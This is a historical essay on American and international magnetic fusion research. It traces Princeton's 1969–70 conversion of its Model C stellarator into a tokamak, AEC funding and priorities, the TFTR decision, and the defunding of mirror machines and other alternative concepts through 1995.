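The laser measurements showed that the electrons held as much heat as the Soviet group had claimed, but the confinement time still had to be inferred from that heat and the power going in. The inference was sound and ruled out Bohm's formula, but it did not provide a replacement. The plasma still escaped far faster than collisions alone could explain. In 1966 Artsimovich had estimated that particle lifetimes fell short by several orders of magnitude. Some theorists at Novosibirsk thought they could explain part of the difference, because particles trapped on the weak-field side of the ring wander further between collisions than the simple theory allows. Kadomtsev wrote that this effect alone might explain the tokamak's losses at high density. It did not explain the heat lost through the electrons, which Smirnov puts at tens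 of times the value from the improved theory. Forty years later, he adds, physicists still could not calculate the losses from first principles.

Without a theory, nobody could predict with confidence how a larger tokamak would behave. Artsimovich had attempted a prediction in his 1966 lecture, using Kadomtsev's estimate of the heat loss from one kind of instability. He found that a reactor with a field of 10 tesla and a density of 10¹⁵ per cubic centimetre would produce more energy than it lost if its plasma were more than about 1 metre in radius. But he warned that the estimate of the loss was accurate only to within a factor of ten. In his formula the necessary radius grows as the cube root of the loss, so if the loss were ten times larger, the radius would have to be more than 2 metres. T-3 had tested confinement in a plasma about 10 centimetres in radius.

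Tokamaks also had known hazards. In 1963 the Kurchatov group had seen the first major disruptions, in which the plasma column abruptly collapses, on a small tokamak called TM-2. A year later T-3 had run into a limit on the plasma density it could hold.

Heating was the clearest problem. Artsimovich calculated that in a reactor with a plasma 1 metre in radius, the current could heat the ions to about ten million degrees, but fusion would need a hundred million. He foresaw no improvement in confinement large enough to close the gap, because in his formula the temperature rose only as the fourth root of any reduction in heat loss. He thought the most natural remedy was to fire beams of fast neutral atoms into the plasma, but said that almost nobody had yet worked on this method.

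## Princeton's conversion of its stellarator and the spread of tokamaks, 1969 to 1975

When the Culham team set up its laser in Moscow, no American laboratory had yet set out to build a tokamak. The AEC paid for fusion research mainly at four laboratories. Princeton worked on stellarators, Livermore in California mostly on mirrors, Los Alamos in New Mexico on pinches, and Oak Ridge in Tennessee on smaller mirror machines.

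American physicists had a reason to overlook the tokamak. Its strong current through a ring of plasma made it resemble a ring-shaped pinch, a design the AEC had given up on. *AEC Policy and Action Paper on Controlled Thermonuclear Research* (Bishop, Dean and Post, 2011) reprints the policy that the AEC sent to Congress in June 1966. In it, the AEC called ring-shaped pinches "hopelessly unstable", though they had once taken up a large part of the world's fusion effort. The resemblance was misleading because a tokamak's coils make a field along the ring strong enough to keep the safety factor above one, while the early pinches had little or no such field.

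### An agency that could not give orders

Most American ring-shaped machines of the late 1960s had a solid conductor inside the plasma, like Ohkawa's multipole. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined two of them in its 1972 review of the fusion programme. In 1967 the AEC approved FM-1, a large multipole at Princeton, and turned down a similar $1.2 million machine at Livermore called the levitron. Livermore redesigned the levitron to cost $477,000, just under the $500,000 threshold for AEC approval, and went ahead. It eventually cost about $850,000. In December 1968 Amasa Bishop, the AEC's fusion director, complained that the country was now building two similar machines "more by happenstance than by coordinated planning", but he then told both laboratories that he would accept their judgment.

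So when the AEC became interested in checking the Soviet result a few months later, it could not order a laboratory to build a tokamak and had to find one that wanted to.

Artsimovich's American tour in the spring of 1969 helped build interest in tokamaks. Gloria Lubkin, a journalist who interviewed him at MIT, where he was based during the visit, reported that he argued against treating Bohm diffusion as a general law. He said the failure to confine plasma was specific to the stellarator, and that other systems might do better or worse. By July, Physics Today had named five institutions that were proposing tokamak experiments: Princeton, Oak Ridge, MIT, the University of Texas and Gulf General Atomic.

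Oak Ridge had the least to lose by switching to tokamaks. In 1967 the AEC's advisory committee had told it to stop work on a planned mirror machine that overlapped with another laboratory's. Oak Ridge's share of the AEC's operating money for fusion fell from 21 per cent in 1967 to 17 per cent in 1969, according to the GAO. The laboratory's first calculations for a tokamak were discouraging, but Pease, visiting from Culham, urged the group to continue. It did, and proposed ORMAK, the Oak Ridge tokamak.

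### Why Princeton changed its mind

Two accounts of Princeton's decision give different reasons for it. Meade (2009), in *50 Years of Fusion Research*, a talk to the Princeton laboratory, said that the laser results turned sceptics into advocates overnight, and that the telephone lines from Dubna to Princeton were busy with instructions for modifying Model C. In the other account, the AEC had already pointed out that Model C would be easy to convert, but Harold Furth, a senior Princeton physicist, refused to consider it. After Oak Ridge announced its plans, Gottlieb, the laboratory's director, took Furth to lunch, and the two men came back explaining how to do the conversion.

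Calls from Dubna may have hurried Princeton's conversion along, but they probably did not start it. Fusion Energy Base's *ST* gives 1 May 1970 as the converted machine's first day of operation, and lists a 1971 engineering paper entitled *Princeton's Symmetrical Tokamak from Proposal to Plasma in 8 Months*, which puts the proposal at the start of September 1969. The Culham team had its results by early August and telephoned them to a meeting of American fusion researchers that month, but Robinson did not present them at Dubna until the autumn. Princeton also cannot have resisted the idea for long, since it was already on the July list of laboratories proposing tokamaks, before the laser results were in.

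The laser results and the threat from Oak Ridge reached Princeton in the same summer, so the dates alone cannot show which mattered more. The historian Joan Lisa Bromberg is a better guide than either anecdote because, according to the American Institute of Physics, she examined the work of all four laboratories and spent considerable time with the people involved. In *Fusion* (1982), she concluded that the field's major decisions came from "a medley of technical, institutional, and political considerations". That fits Princeton well, since the Soviet evidence gave the laboratory its reason to take Model C apart and Oak Ridge gave it more reason to hurry. Princeton was the country's leading laboratory for ring-shaped machines, and if T-3 was as good as it looked, a delay would have let a rival prove it first.

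Years of experiments on Model C had confirmed the Bohm rate of plasma loss. The decision was also easier because Princeton was giving up a disappointing machine and keeping FM-1, its big new multipole.

### From racetrack to ring

Fusion Energy Base's *Model C* describes a stellarator with two semicircular bends, which carried the corkscrew windings, joined by two straight sections. One straight section held the radio-wave heating. The other held a divertor, a device that leads the outermost field lines, and the impurities on them, away from the plasma. Princeton's engineers had to replace this layout with a circular ring, so they called the new machine the Symmetric Tokamak, or ST.

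In a ring that is symmetric all the way round, each particle keeps a constant value of a quantity much like angular momentum, which stops it from drifting far from its magnetic surface unless it collides with something. Particles in a racetrack are not guaranteed to stay near their surfaces, because the field changes between the bends and the straights.

The engineers cut into the stellarator's supporting structure, added field coils and installed a wider vacuum vessel. The extra width was essential because the kink limit on the current grows with the square of the plasma's radius. Model C's plasma was at most 7.5 centimetres in radius in a track 12 metres long, so at 3.5 tesla its limit was about 50,000 amperes. *The ORMAK-F/BX Facility* (Roberts, 1973), an Oak Ridge planning paper, gives the ST a plasma 14 centimetres in radius in a ring 1.09 metres in radius. At 4 tesla, the limit for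 those dimensions is about 360,000 amperes. Tokamaks run below the limit, but the conversion raised it about sevenfold. The engineers also had to change the transformers that drove the current.

The ring of current also pushes itself outward, for the same reason that a kink grows, so the machine needed a weak vertical field to push it back in. The required field is μ₀I/(4πR) times a factor of three or four that depends on the plasma's shape and pressure. For 100,000 amperes in the ST, this is about 0.03 tesla, less than a hundredth of the main field. The outward push is the same everywhere in a round ring, so a few circular loops of cable can supply the vertical field.

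The last addition was a copper liner around the plasma. When the plasma moves towards the copper, it induces currents there that push it back. Soviet researchers considered such a shell vital to stability.

Meade says the conversion took six months and Fusion Energy Base says five, which leaves two or three of the eight months for design and approval. The ST was producing its first results by June 1970. Both sources say it quickly matched T-3, and Meade adds that it then surpassed it. Its coils could reach 3.5 to 4.5 tesla, compared with 2 to 2.5 for T-3, and before it closed in 1974 it recorded an electron temperature of 2.2 keV, about twice the highest laser reading from T-3. The Culham team had already confirmed the Soviet group's temperatures, but the ST showed that a different group could get the same performance from a different machine, which made it hard to attribute T-3's results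 to something peculiar to the Soviet machine or laboratory.

The AEC emphasized this result, telling GAO that the ST had confined plasma of "near thermonuclear temperature and density". That description was generous, since the ST's electrons were at 2.2 keV and a reactor needs ions at 10 keV or more. The AEC also said that a reactor's confinement would be adequate if larger plasmas behaved similarly, a conclusion that rested entirely on that assumption.

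### What the conversion cost

GAO listed 13 major fusion machines that the laboratories had built from operating funds since 1966. One of Princeton's four entries was "Stellarator Modification III", at $766,000. GAO did not explain the name, but it must be the ST. The other three Princeton entries were two internal-conductor rings, FM-1 and the spherator, and a second tokamak, so the list would otherwise omit the ST, which the AEC counted among its main achievements.

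The conversion was inexpensive by comparison. ORMAK cost $2.19 million, nearly three times as much, and FM-1 cost $4.94 million. GAO's 13 machines are grouped by type below.

| Type | Machines | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings with internal conductors | FM-1, spherator, levitron | $6.3 million | 32% |
| Mirrors | Baseball II, 2XII, IMP | $4.9 million | 25% |
| Tokamaks | ST, ATC, ORMAK | $4.3 million | 22% |
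| Astron, a mirror with a ring of fast electrons | three modifications | $2.3 million | 12% |
| Theta pinch | Scyllac | $1.7 million | 9% |

The list excludes separate construction money, so it understates the cost of some projects. Even so, the first three American tokamaks together cost less than FM-1, and a laboratory in these years could try a tokamak without giving up much else.

On 21 May 1970, three weeks after the ST started, Princeton received permission from a local AEC office to build a control room for its next tokamak, the Adiabatic Toroidal Compressor (ATC). AEC headquarters did not approve the machine itself until February 1971.

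### ORMAK and the AEC's priorities

Oak Ridge had planned a machine to match the Soviet TM-3, but the early results from Princeton's ST made it redundant. The Oak Ridge team redesigned ORMAK as a larger tokamak around the same transformer core and planned to heat it with beams of neutral atoms, the method Artsimovich had recommended. GAO dates ORMAK's first operation to May 1971, but it did not produce useful physics results until early 1972.

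In a letter accompanying Oak Ridge's fiscal 1972 budget, the AEC told the laboratory that ORMAK would be the most important single experiment in the American fusion programme. It expected Oak Ridge to give ORMAK's experiments the highest priority. GAO criticised the letter because the AEC had not explained why it ranked ORMAK first or told the other laboratories how their own work ranked.

First place in the AEC's ranking did not bring much money. GAO's chart of operating funds by laboratory gives these figures for its first and last years.

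| | 1967 | Share | 1972 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | $6.8 million | 30% | $7.5 million | 24% |
| Princeton | $6.3 million | 28% | $8.0 million | 26% |
| Oak Ridge | $4.7 million | 21% | $5.8 million | 19% |
| Los Alamos | $2.4 million | 11% | $4.7 million | 15% |
| Universities and others | $2.2 million | 10% | $5.0 million | 16% |

Livermore, the mirror laboratory, lost share but not dollars. Princeton and Oak Ridge, the two laboratories with tokamaks, lost share as well, and the gains went to Los Alamos, which worked on pinches, and to outside groups. Livermore's smaller share is therefore not evidence that the tokamak was squeezing out its rivals. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over these years, so in real terms Livermore's funding shrank by roughly a tenth, while Princeton's and Oak Ridge's stayed flat. Laboratories built the early American tokamaks mostly with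 resources they already had.

The AEC's total spending on fusion, including equipment and construction, was $34.3 million in 1970 and $33.2 million in 1972. In June 1971 President Nixon announced an extra $2 million. T-3 had increased optimism more than funding. Caltech reported that Roy Gould, the professor who succeeded Bishop at the AEC in 1970, now thought controlled fusion was only a matter of time and mainly credited the Russian machine.

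As late as February 1973, the AEC ranked other concepts alongside the tokamak. Physics Today reported that month that three experiments had ranked highest: a new tokamak at Princeton, the Scyllac theta pinch at Los Alamos and the 2XII mirror at Livermore. The magazine put the product of density and confinement time at about 10¹² seconds per cubic centimetre for tokamaks, about 5 × 10¹¹ for Scyllac and only 5 × 10¹⁰ for the mirror, though the mirror's particle energies reached 8 keV.

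### Tokamaks around the world

Laboratories abroad also built tokamaks. Meade's incomplete list of medium-sized tokamaks from the 1970s names eleven, including American machines. France built TFR, Japan built JFT-2a, and Germany built ASDEX. Culham opened DITE in 1975.

Many of these machines went beyond copying T-3 and addressed problems that Meade lists, among them how confinement changed with size and current, how to heat the plasma by other means, how to drive the current without a transformer, and how to keep impurities out. JFT-2a, ASDEX and DITE tested divertors. Ohkawa's group at General Atomic experimented with plasmas with noncircular cross-sections. Princeton's ATC, according to Physics Today's *Princeton tokamak exceeds supposed density limit* (1973), worked without the copper shell that researchers had thought essential. It also heated its plasma by compressing it, and showed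 no sign of a density limit.

MIT's Alcator, a compact tokamak with a very strong magnetic field, had the best result of the period. In November 1975 its group reported a product of density and confinement time above 10¹³ seconds per cubic centimetre, five times the figure for any other confinement experiment, according to Physics Today's *Promising new results from Alcator* (1976). Breakeven, where fusion power equals the power put into the plasma, would require a product of about 10¹⁴ at an ion temperature of 6 keV.

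Meade notes that Germany and Japan, which also adopted the tokamak, carried on the main stellarator work through the 1970s and 1980s. Princeton, where the stellarator began, ended its stellarator work. A correspondent in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Tokamak vs stellerator* later called this shutdown and the rush to tokamaks arguably the most important episode in the history of American magnetic fusion.

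### The Princeton Large Torus

By 1971 researchers needed an experiment to show whether a bigger tokamak would hold its heat longer. Princeton finished designing the Princeton Large Torus (PLT) early that year. Its plasma was to be about 40 centimetres in radius and carry a current of up to about a million amperes. If confinement time grew as the square of the radius, as it does when heat leaks out by diffusion, PLT would hold its heat about eight times longer than the ST, other things being equal.

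The other question was how to heat the plasma. Oak Ridge had done much of the early work on neutral beams, but Princeton fitted a low-powered set to ATC and reported a clear effect in 1973, before ORMAK's beams were working. The matter then became urgent because Soviet theorists had calculated that a hotter plasma, in which particles seldom collide, would develop a new instability. Particles trapped on the weak-field side of the ring would drive it, and heat might escape as fast as the beams could supply it. In 1975, with PLT nearly complete, the federal fusion managers told Princeton to add powerful beams and test the prediction directly.

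PLT began operating in December 1975, and the answers took another three years. Herman's *Fusion* (1990) describes Princeton's physicists defending an ion temperature of 5.5 keV, three times the previous record, before several hundred sceptical colleagues at Innsbruck in August 1978. The predicted instability did not appear. In "Recent progress in tokamak experiments" (*Physics Today*, 1979), Murakami of Oak Ridge and Eubank of Princeton gave PLT's confinement time as 100 milliseconds, ten times the figure reported for T-3. If confinement time increased with the square of the radius, the improvement would be 7 to 16 times. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because PLT also differed from T-3 in magnetic field and density.

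### A test reactor before the results were in

The AEC went ahead before it had those answers. Its fusion office had changed since Bishop's time, when it deferred to the laboratories. It became a separate division in December 1971, with a director and five professional staff, and was reorganised in August 1972 under Robert Hirsch, who planned to more than double the technical staff. In July 1973 Hirsch's office proposed to Congress a tokamak that would burn deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power reactor would use. Most earlier experiments had used hydrogen or deuterium alone.

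Oak Ridge began designing a very large tokamak. Existing tokamaks had reached a density times confinement time of 10¹² at 2 keV, and the new machine was supposed to reach 10¹⁴ at 6 keV. Many physicists thought that a hundredfold jump was too much to promise. Physics Today's *AEC approves Princeton Tokamak and compares designs* (1974) includes Gottlieb and T. Kenneth Fowler, the head of fusion at Livermore, among the sceptics. Roberts, at Oak Ridge, had argued in October 1973 that a major machine needed at least a five-year head start, so design work had to begin before anyone knew how the current experiments would turn out.

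The way out was a scheme that Furth and two Princeton colleagues had published in 1971. Beams fire deuterium at 150 keV into a cooler tritium plasma, and the fast nuclei fuse as they slow down, so the whole mixture doesn't have to be hot enough to react, as it does in an ordinary fusion plasma. Breakeven then requires a product of density and confinement time of only 10¹³ s/cm³, a tenth of the usual figure. But because the fusion depends on the beams, a success would not show that a plasma could keep itself hot.

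In January 1974 Hirsch asked for two designs on these lines, one from Oak Ridge and one from Princeton with the engineering company Westinghouse. Both were tokamaks. Oak Ridge proposed a larger ring with superconducting magnets, and Princeton proposed what was largely a bigger PLT, with water-cooled copper magnets. After a large meeting in Washington in July, the AEC's coordinating committee recommended going ahead, and Hirsch's division chose Princeton. The committee consisted of Hirsch, three of his assistants and the fusion directors of the four laboratories. Its predecessor had also included four independent scientists. Physics Today, with Hirsch as its source, reported that former sceptics, including Gottlieb and Fowler, heartily endorsed the decision.

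Herman describes more conflict. She writes that Hirsch forced Princeton's scientists to build a bigger machine than they felt they could justify, and they called him "a young man in a hurry". Years later he defended himself by saying that a programme that does not hurry never gets far enough to find out that it was wrong and change course. The two accounts are compatible, because physicists who had objected to a hundredfold jump could sincerely welcome a smaller one and still feel pushed.

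The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) was to have a ring with a radius of 2.7 metres and a plasma with a radius of nearly a metre. Its designers expected 10 megawatts of beam power to produce about 10 megawatts of fusion power in neutrons and 2 more in helium nuclei, for a few tenths of a second every five minutes. This counted as breakeven only because the calculation excluded the several hundred megawatts needed for the magnets.

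When a reporter asked why Princeton should build TFTR before PLT was finished, Furth replied that TFTR was only a mild extrapolation and that PLT's results would arrive while the design could still change. By then the oil embargo of 1973 had made energy research a national priority. Construction of TFTR began in 1976, and within three years Western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had each started a giant tokamak. Meade admired these machines but described them as very large steps taken before all the research behind them was complete. TFTR's estimated cost was $200 million, about 260 times the cost of converting Model C and nearly half of what the AEC had spent on fusion between 1951 and 1972.

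## How mirrors and other alternatives lost American funding, 1973 to 1995

While work on TFTR continued, the American government expanded its research on other designs in the late 1970s and paid for a magnetic mirror on a similar scale. Most of the mirror programme closed between 1984 and 1987, and most of the smaller projects closed between 1990 and 1994. Both rounds of closures began after Congress cut the total fusion budget.

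### Money after the oil embargo

The oil embargo of October 1973 led Congress to seek energy sources that no foreign supplier could cut off. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists what Congress appropriated for magnetic fusion each fiscal year. The table gives the years around the turning points in funding.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | In 2000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
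| 1973 | $40 million | $144 million |
| 1977 | $312 million | $815 million |
| 1984 | $471 million | $739 million |
| 1987 | $346 million | $495 million |
| 1991 | $275 million | $336 million |
| 1995 | $373 million | $411 million |
| 1996 | $244 million | $263 million |

The fusion budget grew nearly sixfold in real terms in the four years to 1977, and in three of those years Congress approved more than the administration had requested. Appropriations kept rising until 1984, but after 1977 they rose more slowly than inflation.

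With this much money, the government could fund a rival to the tokamak, and in 1977 Livermore began building the Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF). Edwin Kintner, then the official in charge of fusion, later explained that everybody had been concentrating on tokamaks and that he wanted "these tokamak guys to have to look over their shoulders". Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* takes the remark from a 1987 article in *Science*, which also quotes Fowler, Livermore's head of fusion, calling the building of big machines "a mixture of lead times, resources, prudence and gambling".

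In 1978 an outside panel chaired by John Foster endorsed the plan. According to *The Fusion Energy Program* (1995), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the panel backed a "two-horse race" between the tokamak and the mirror, which other concepts could join if they became serious contenders. Some critics already thought the focus on tokamaks was narrowing the search too early. Others doubted the budget could support several large machines at once.

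In 1980 the Energy Research Advisory Board, which advised the Department of Energy (DOE), called for the magnetic fusion budget to double within seven years. Congress passed a law the same year that set 2000 as the target for a demonstration power plant but, as doubters had expected, never appropriated the funds to meet that date.

### Plugging the ends of a mirror

Livermore turned to the tandem mirror to reduce the leak through a mirror's open ends. This design has a long central section that holds most of the plasma, with a small mirror machine at each end as a plug.

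The plugs work by electric charge. Electrons are light and fast, so they escape from a mirror more readily than ions do and leave the plasma positively charged. If the plasma in the plugs is denser than in the centre, the plugs settle at a higher positive voltage. An ion leaving the centre then has to climb an electrical hill, and most ions are too slow to get over it. When the electrons have the same temperature throughout, the height of the hill is

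φ = (kT/e) × ln(n_plug / n_centre),

where kT/e is the electron temperature in volts and the n's are the two densities. If the plugs are ten times as dense as the centre, the hill is 2.3 times the electron temperature. For ions at that temperature, only about 3 per cent at any moment are moving fast enough along the field to get over.

The height of the hill grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the plugs' density and the centre's. Doubling that ratio from 10 to 20 raises the hill from 2.3 to 3.0 times the electron temperature. The plugs are themselves ordinary mirrors that leak through collisions, and their losses rise with the square of their density. Doubling their density therefore quadruples the losses, all of which beams of fast atoms have to replace.

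Livermore's physicists found a more efficient way to raise the hill, called a thermal barrier. They made the voltage dip between the centre and each plug. Few electrons from the centre can cross the dip, so microwaves can heat the plug's electrons without having to heat all the others. Hotter electrons make a taller hill, so the plug can be less dense. However, the dip attracts positive ions. Those that collide while crossing it can become trapped, and their charge gradually fills the dip, so the machine has to keep removing them.

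In 1977 the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over fusion from the AEC, approved $11 million for a small tandem mirror, the Tandem Mirror Experiment (TMX), according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*. After TMX succeeded, DOE decided in 1980 to expand MFTF from a single mirror into a tandem called MFTF-B, as Physics Today's *A tandem mirror in place at MFTF* (1981) reported. Each end needed a superconducting magnet of about 375 tons, and the vacuum vessel grew to 58 metres long.

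The redesign repeated the risk Princeton had taken with TFTR, committing to a large machine before a smaller one had tested the physics it relied on. MFTF-B came to depend on thermal barriers, but TMX-U, the upgraded TMX, did not begin operating with them until 1983, when MFTF-B was well under construction. PLT's results had arrived in time to justify Princeton's decision, but TMX-U's results were much less favourable.

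### What the smaller mirrors found

In July 1986 the mirror groups requested funding in *Proposed Tandem Mirror Research Program for FY87* (Baldwin, Correll and colleagues, 1986). They reported that the plugs worked when the density of the central plasma was below about 3 × 10¹² particles per cubic centimetre, but that strong plugging failed at higher densities. Their target was 10¹³, the low end of the range the Culham team had measured in T-3 in 1969.

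An experiment on TMX-U that March had provided a clue to the cause. When the operators turned on the beams that fed the plugs, losses through the ends fell and the density in the centre rose quickly, but then the plugging failed. Just before the failure, the ions trapped in the voltage dip had the same temperature as the ions passing through from the centre, which suggested that collisions were filling the dip faster than the machine could empty it. This would explain why the plugging failed at high density, because collisions in a given volume increase with the square of the density. Baldwin and colleagues called the result preliminary.

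Gamma-10, a Japanese tandem mirror with differently shaped plugs, had also lost its plugging when its barriers filled. The same trouble in two different designs suggested a problem with the method rather than with one machine. MIT's new tandem mirror, Tara, became unstable when plugging began. Phaedrus, a small machine at Wisconsin, did reach 10¹³, but with a modified barrier that the groups did not expect to work in a reactor.

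By comparison, TFTR had reached ion temperatures of 20 keV and about a quarter of the conditions for breakeven by the autumn of 1986, according to the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Report of the Technical Panel on Magnetic Fusion* (1986). TFTR was far larger and costlier than TMX-U, so comparing their results does not show which design was better. But TFTR was performing well, and the mirror groups still had to show that their central idea worked at a useful density.

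### The machine that never ran

The fusion budget had begun to fall by then. Oil prices had dropped from their peak, and the Reagan administration did not want the government to build demonstration reactors. For the fiscal year that began in October 1984, Congress cut $43 million from a request of $483 million. *Congress cuts magnetic fusion budget, so DOE orders cutbacks* (Physics Today, 1984) reports that DOE cut MFTF-B's operating budget by $15 million and TFTR's by $9 million. The Elmo Bumpy Torus at Oak Ridge, a ring of linked mirrors that had once been the best-funded alternative after MFTF, was likely to close.

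Tokamaks were affected too. Princeton stood to lose PLT, and Oak Ridge was to replace its ISX tokamak with a stellarator. Congress also told DOE not to spend money analysing fusion concepts that the programme was not already funding, which shut out new ideas while work on the existing alternatives was shrinking.

Two more years of cuts followed. By 1987 the budget was a third lower in real terms than in 1984 by Rowberg's figures, or 38 per cent lower according to the Energy Research Advisory Board, which used a different measure of inflation.

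Livermore dedicated MFTF-B on Friday 21 February 1986, before about 300 guests. The administration's budget had already proposed closing the machine, and Energy Secretary John Herrington sent a letter congratulating the staff and telling them that the deficit required him to put it on standby. Beautiful Public Data dates the shutdown to the same day, while Last Tech Age's *The MFTF-B story* puts it on the day after. Livermore's own history says only that it came shortly after the ceremonies.

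The machine had passed its engineering tests but never held a plasma experiment, and it probably was not ready for one. In *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B)*, a status report from the year before the dedication, Karpenko (1985) expected operation to begin in 1988, with performance approaching breakeven. The dedication seems to have marked the end of construction, with more equipment and preparation still to come.

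Livermore and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) both put its cost at $372 million, the usual figure. OTA gives $330 million elsewhere in the same report, and The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* gave $246 million when Livermore began salvaging the magnets three years later.

### Money or physics?

OTA concluded that budget constraints seemed to have decided MFTF-B's fate, though it acknowledged the concerns raised by the smaller mirrors. Running the machine would have cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and DOE decided it could not afford to operate both MFTF-B and TFTR. A DOE official told Congress in 1988 that the department was eliminating the whole mirror programme for budgetary rather than technical reasons.

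A shortage of money forced DOE to close something, but the experimental record is the obvious reason it closed the mirror and kept the tokamak. By 1986, TFTR had produced strong results, while TMX-U had an unsolved problem. The Energy Research Advisory Board's panel called the deferral of MFTF-B difficult but necessary. The panel's members included Melvin Gottlieb, the former director of the Princeton laboratory, but no one from Livermore.

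DOE's treatment of the smaller mirrors is harder to defend on technical grounds. Baldwin and colleagues offered it three ways to find out why plugging failed. The first kept to the planned budget of $8.1 million for TMX-U, Tara and Phaedrus together. Another $3.9 million would keep Tara running for the full year, and another $16.4 million would keep both Tara and TMX-U running. The $16.4 million was less than 5 per cent of the 1987 fusion budget, and the groups thought this option offered the best chance of an answer. DOE closed TMX-U. The groups were appealing for their own jobs, and they admitted that Tara might need more than a year. Even so, the experiments would have tested the physics MFTF-B depended on, at a small fraction of its construction cost.

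The groups accepted that restarting MFTF-B would require a larger national fusion budget even if the small machines succeeded. They estimated that continuing mirror research without MFTF-B would cost at least $25 million a year.

Charles Armentrout, who worked on tokamaks in the 1980s, rejects the view that mirrors lost to tokamaks on performance. On his blog, Last Tech Age, he writes, "that competition never happened." He is right about the contest the Foster panel had endorsed, which required two large machines, because only one of them ever ran. *Alternate Concepts for Fusion Energy*, a chapter of OTA's report, says more cautiously that MFTF-B produced no evidence for or against the mirror because it never operated.

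But mirrors and tokamaks had competed on a smaller scale, and the mirrors were losing. William Labiak, who worked on MFTF-B from 1977 to 1986, wrote in a comment on Armentrout's article that the thermal barriers had failed on TMX-U because the plasma leaked out too fast. He thought MFTF-B's design could at best have yielded five times the power put into the plasma. In his view, mirrors made sense mainly in hybrid reactors, where fusion neutrons would release more energy by splitting heavier atoms in a surrounding layer. His verdict on the barriers is harsher than that of the 1986 report, which found that they worked at low density. But he had no obvious reason to favour the tokamak.

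DOE seems to have stopped the mirror programme before anyone had shown whether its serious problem could be solved.

### The smaller projects

After the mirror programme ended, several cheaper alternatives remained, most of them much less developed than the tokamak. Three were new or had changed a lot since the 1960s.

A reversed-field pinch, which descends from ZETA, has a magnetic field along the ring that changes direction near the plasma's edge. It needs a field only about a tenth as strong as a tokamak's, so a reactor could be more compact, but it held heat poorly. A field-reversed configuration is a short, hollow cylinder of plasma whose own current closes the magnetic field lines around it. It sits in a straight chamber, which is easier to build than a ring. A spheromak is also compact, and currents in its plasma produce most of the field, so no coils have to pass through the hole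 in the middle of the plasma.

These projects lost their support in the early 1990s. DOE had partly funded the design of a new tokamak, the Compact Ignition Tokamak, and American work on ITER by what it called "taxing" other research. The estimated cost of the new tokamak rose from $360 million to almost $1 billion. In 1990 a panel appointed by the energy secretary recommended large budget increases and an independent programme to develop alternatives. Congress instead cut the fiscal 1991 budget to $275 million, $50 million less than both the request and the amount each chamber had first approved. DOE then cancelled the new tokamak as well.

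OTA listed seven machines for alternate concepts that DOE had closed, cancelled or run on reduced budgets since the mid-1980s. The table below adds the main reason in each case, where OTA's account supports one.

| Machine | Concept | Cost | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFTF-B | Mirror | $372 million | Closed in 1986 without operating | Budget, with technical doubts |
| CPRF | Reversed-field pinch | $58 million, unfinished | Cancelled during construction | Budget |
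| ATF | Stellarator | $19 million | Ran intermittently; mothballed in 1994 | Budget |
| LSX | Field-reversed configuration | $14 million | Ran briefly; moved to tokamak research | Budget |
| S-1 | Spheromak | $9 million | Ran from 1983 to 1987 | None given |
| Maryland Spheromak | Spheromak | $4 million | Phased out in 1992 | Missed its expected performance |
| MST | Reversed-field pinch | $4 million | Ran on a reduced budget from 1988 | Budget |

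MFTF-B accounts for more than three-quarters of the total cost. The other six machines together cost $108 million, about half of what Congress authorised for TFTR in 1975.

The clearest case of waste among them is the reversed-field pinch at Los Alamos, which DOE cancelled when it was about three-quarters built. OTA's table dates the cancellation to 1992, but another chapter of its report dates it to 1990. The table's $58 million is evidently the amount already spent, since the text gives $75 million as the price of the whole machine, which it calls ZT-H. The concept's poor confinement was a real objection to it as a reactor, but the machine was meant to investigate that problem. Research continued abroad on RFX, an Italian machine of similar size that began operating in 1991.

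LSX's builders had expected about $3 million a year for experiments on whether a field-reversed configuration could hold its heat. The start-up tests were encouraging, but just as the device became ready to use, DOE withdrew the money and provided about a quarter as much for a different project, using LSX to inject fuel into tokamaks. OTA gives two dates for the end of construction, 1990 in its text and 1992 in its table. Nobody knew whether field-reversed configurations would work at reactor scale, and the cancelled experiments would have begun to test this at low cost.

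The Advanced Toroidal Facility (ATF) at Oak Ridge had the strongest technical case for survival. It was the world's largest stellarator when Oak Ridge completed it in 1987 or 1988 (OTA gives both dates), and it opened in 1990. OTA considered the stellarator the only alternative that had come close to the tokamak's temperatures, densities and confinement times. It attributed ATF's early retirement to the budget, not poor performance.

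In *Report on Program Strategy for U.S. Magnetic Fusion Energy Research*, DOE's advisers Conn, Ness and colleagues (1992) recommended restarting ATF in fiscal 1994 if the budget grew by 5 per cent a year above inflation. They said that designing ITER and running TFTR on deuterium and tritium should come first under any budget. Funding stayed level in real terms in 1994, and DOE mothballed ATF that year.

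The budgetary explanation fits the spheromaks least well. The Maryland machine performed below expectations, which is an ordinary reason to stop an experiment. Princeton's S-1 ran for four years and demonstrated some of the concept's basic physics before it closed.

### "Prematurely narrow"

In its budget request for fiscal 1993, DOE told Congress that a shortage of money had forced the programme to "prematurely narrow its focus to the tokamak concept" and to eliminate major work on alternatives. DOE was asking for money and so had a reason to blame its budget, but it was also admitting that it had stopped research it thought worth continuing. OTA found that many fusion researchers, including supporters of the tokamak, also thought that research worth continuing.

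OTA also warned that the alternatives' weaker results might reflect a lack of sustained work rather than limited potential. This is persuasive for LSX and the Los Alamos pinch, which never had the chance to produce results that would have justified a larger machine. It is less persuasive for the tandem mirror, which had run into a specific failure on machines in two countries. OTA did not think the evidence in 1995 justified a large experiment on any magnetic alternative except the stellarator.

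The narrowing to tokamaks also became harder to reverse. A 1992 advisory panel reported that DOE had led researchers to believe they should not even submit proposals for anything else. The reasoning was that if a small experiment succeeded, DOE would have no money for the larger one that should follow, so it was better not to start.

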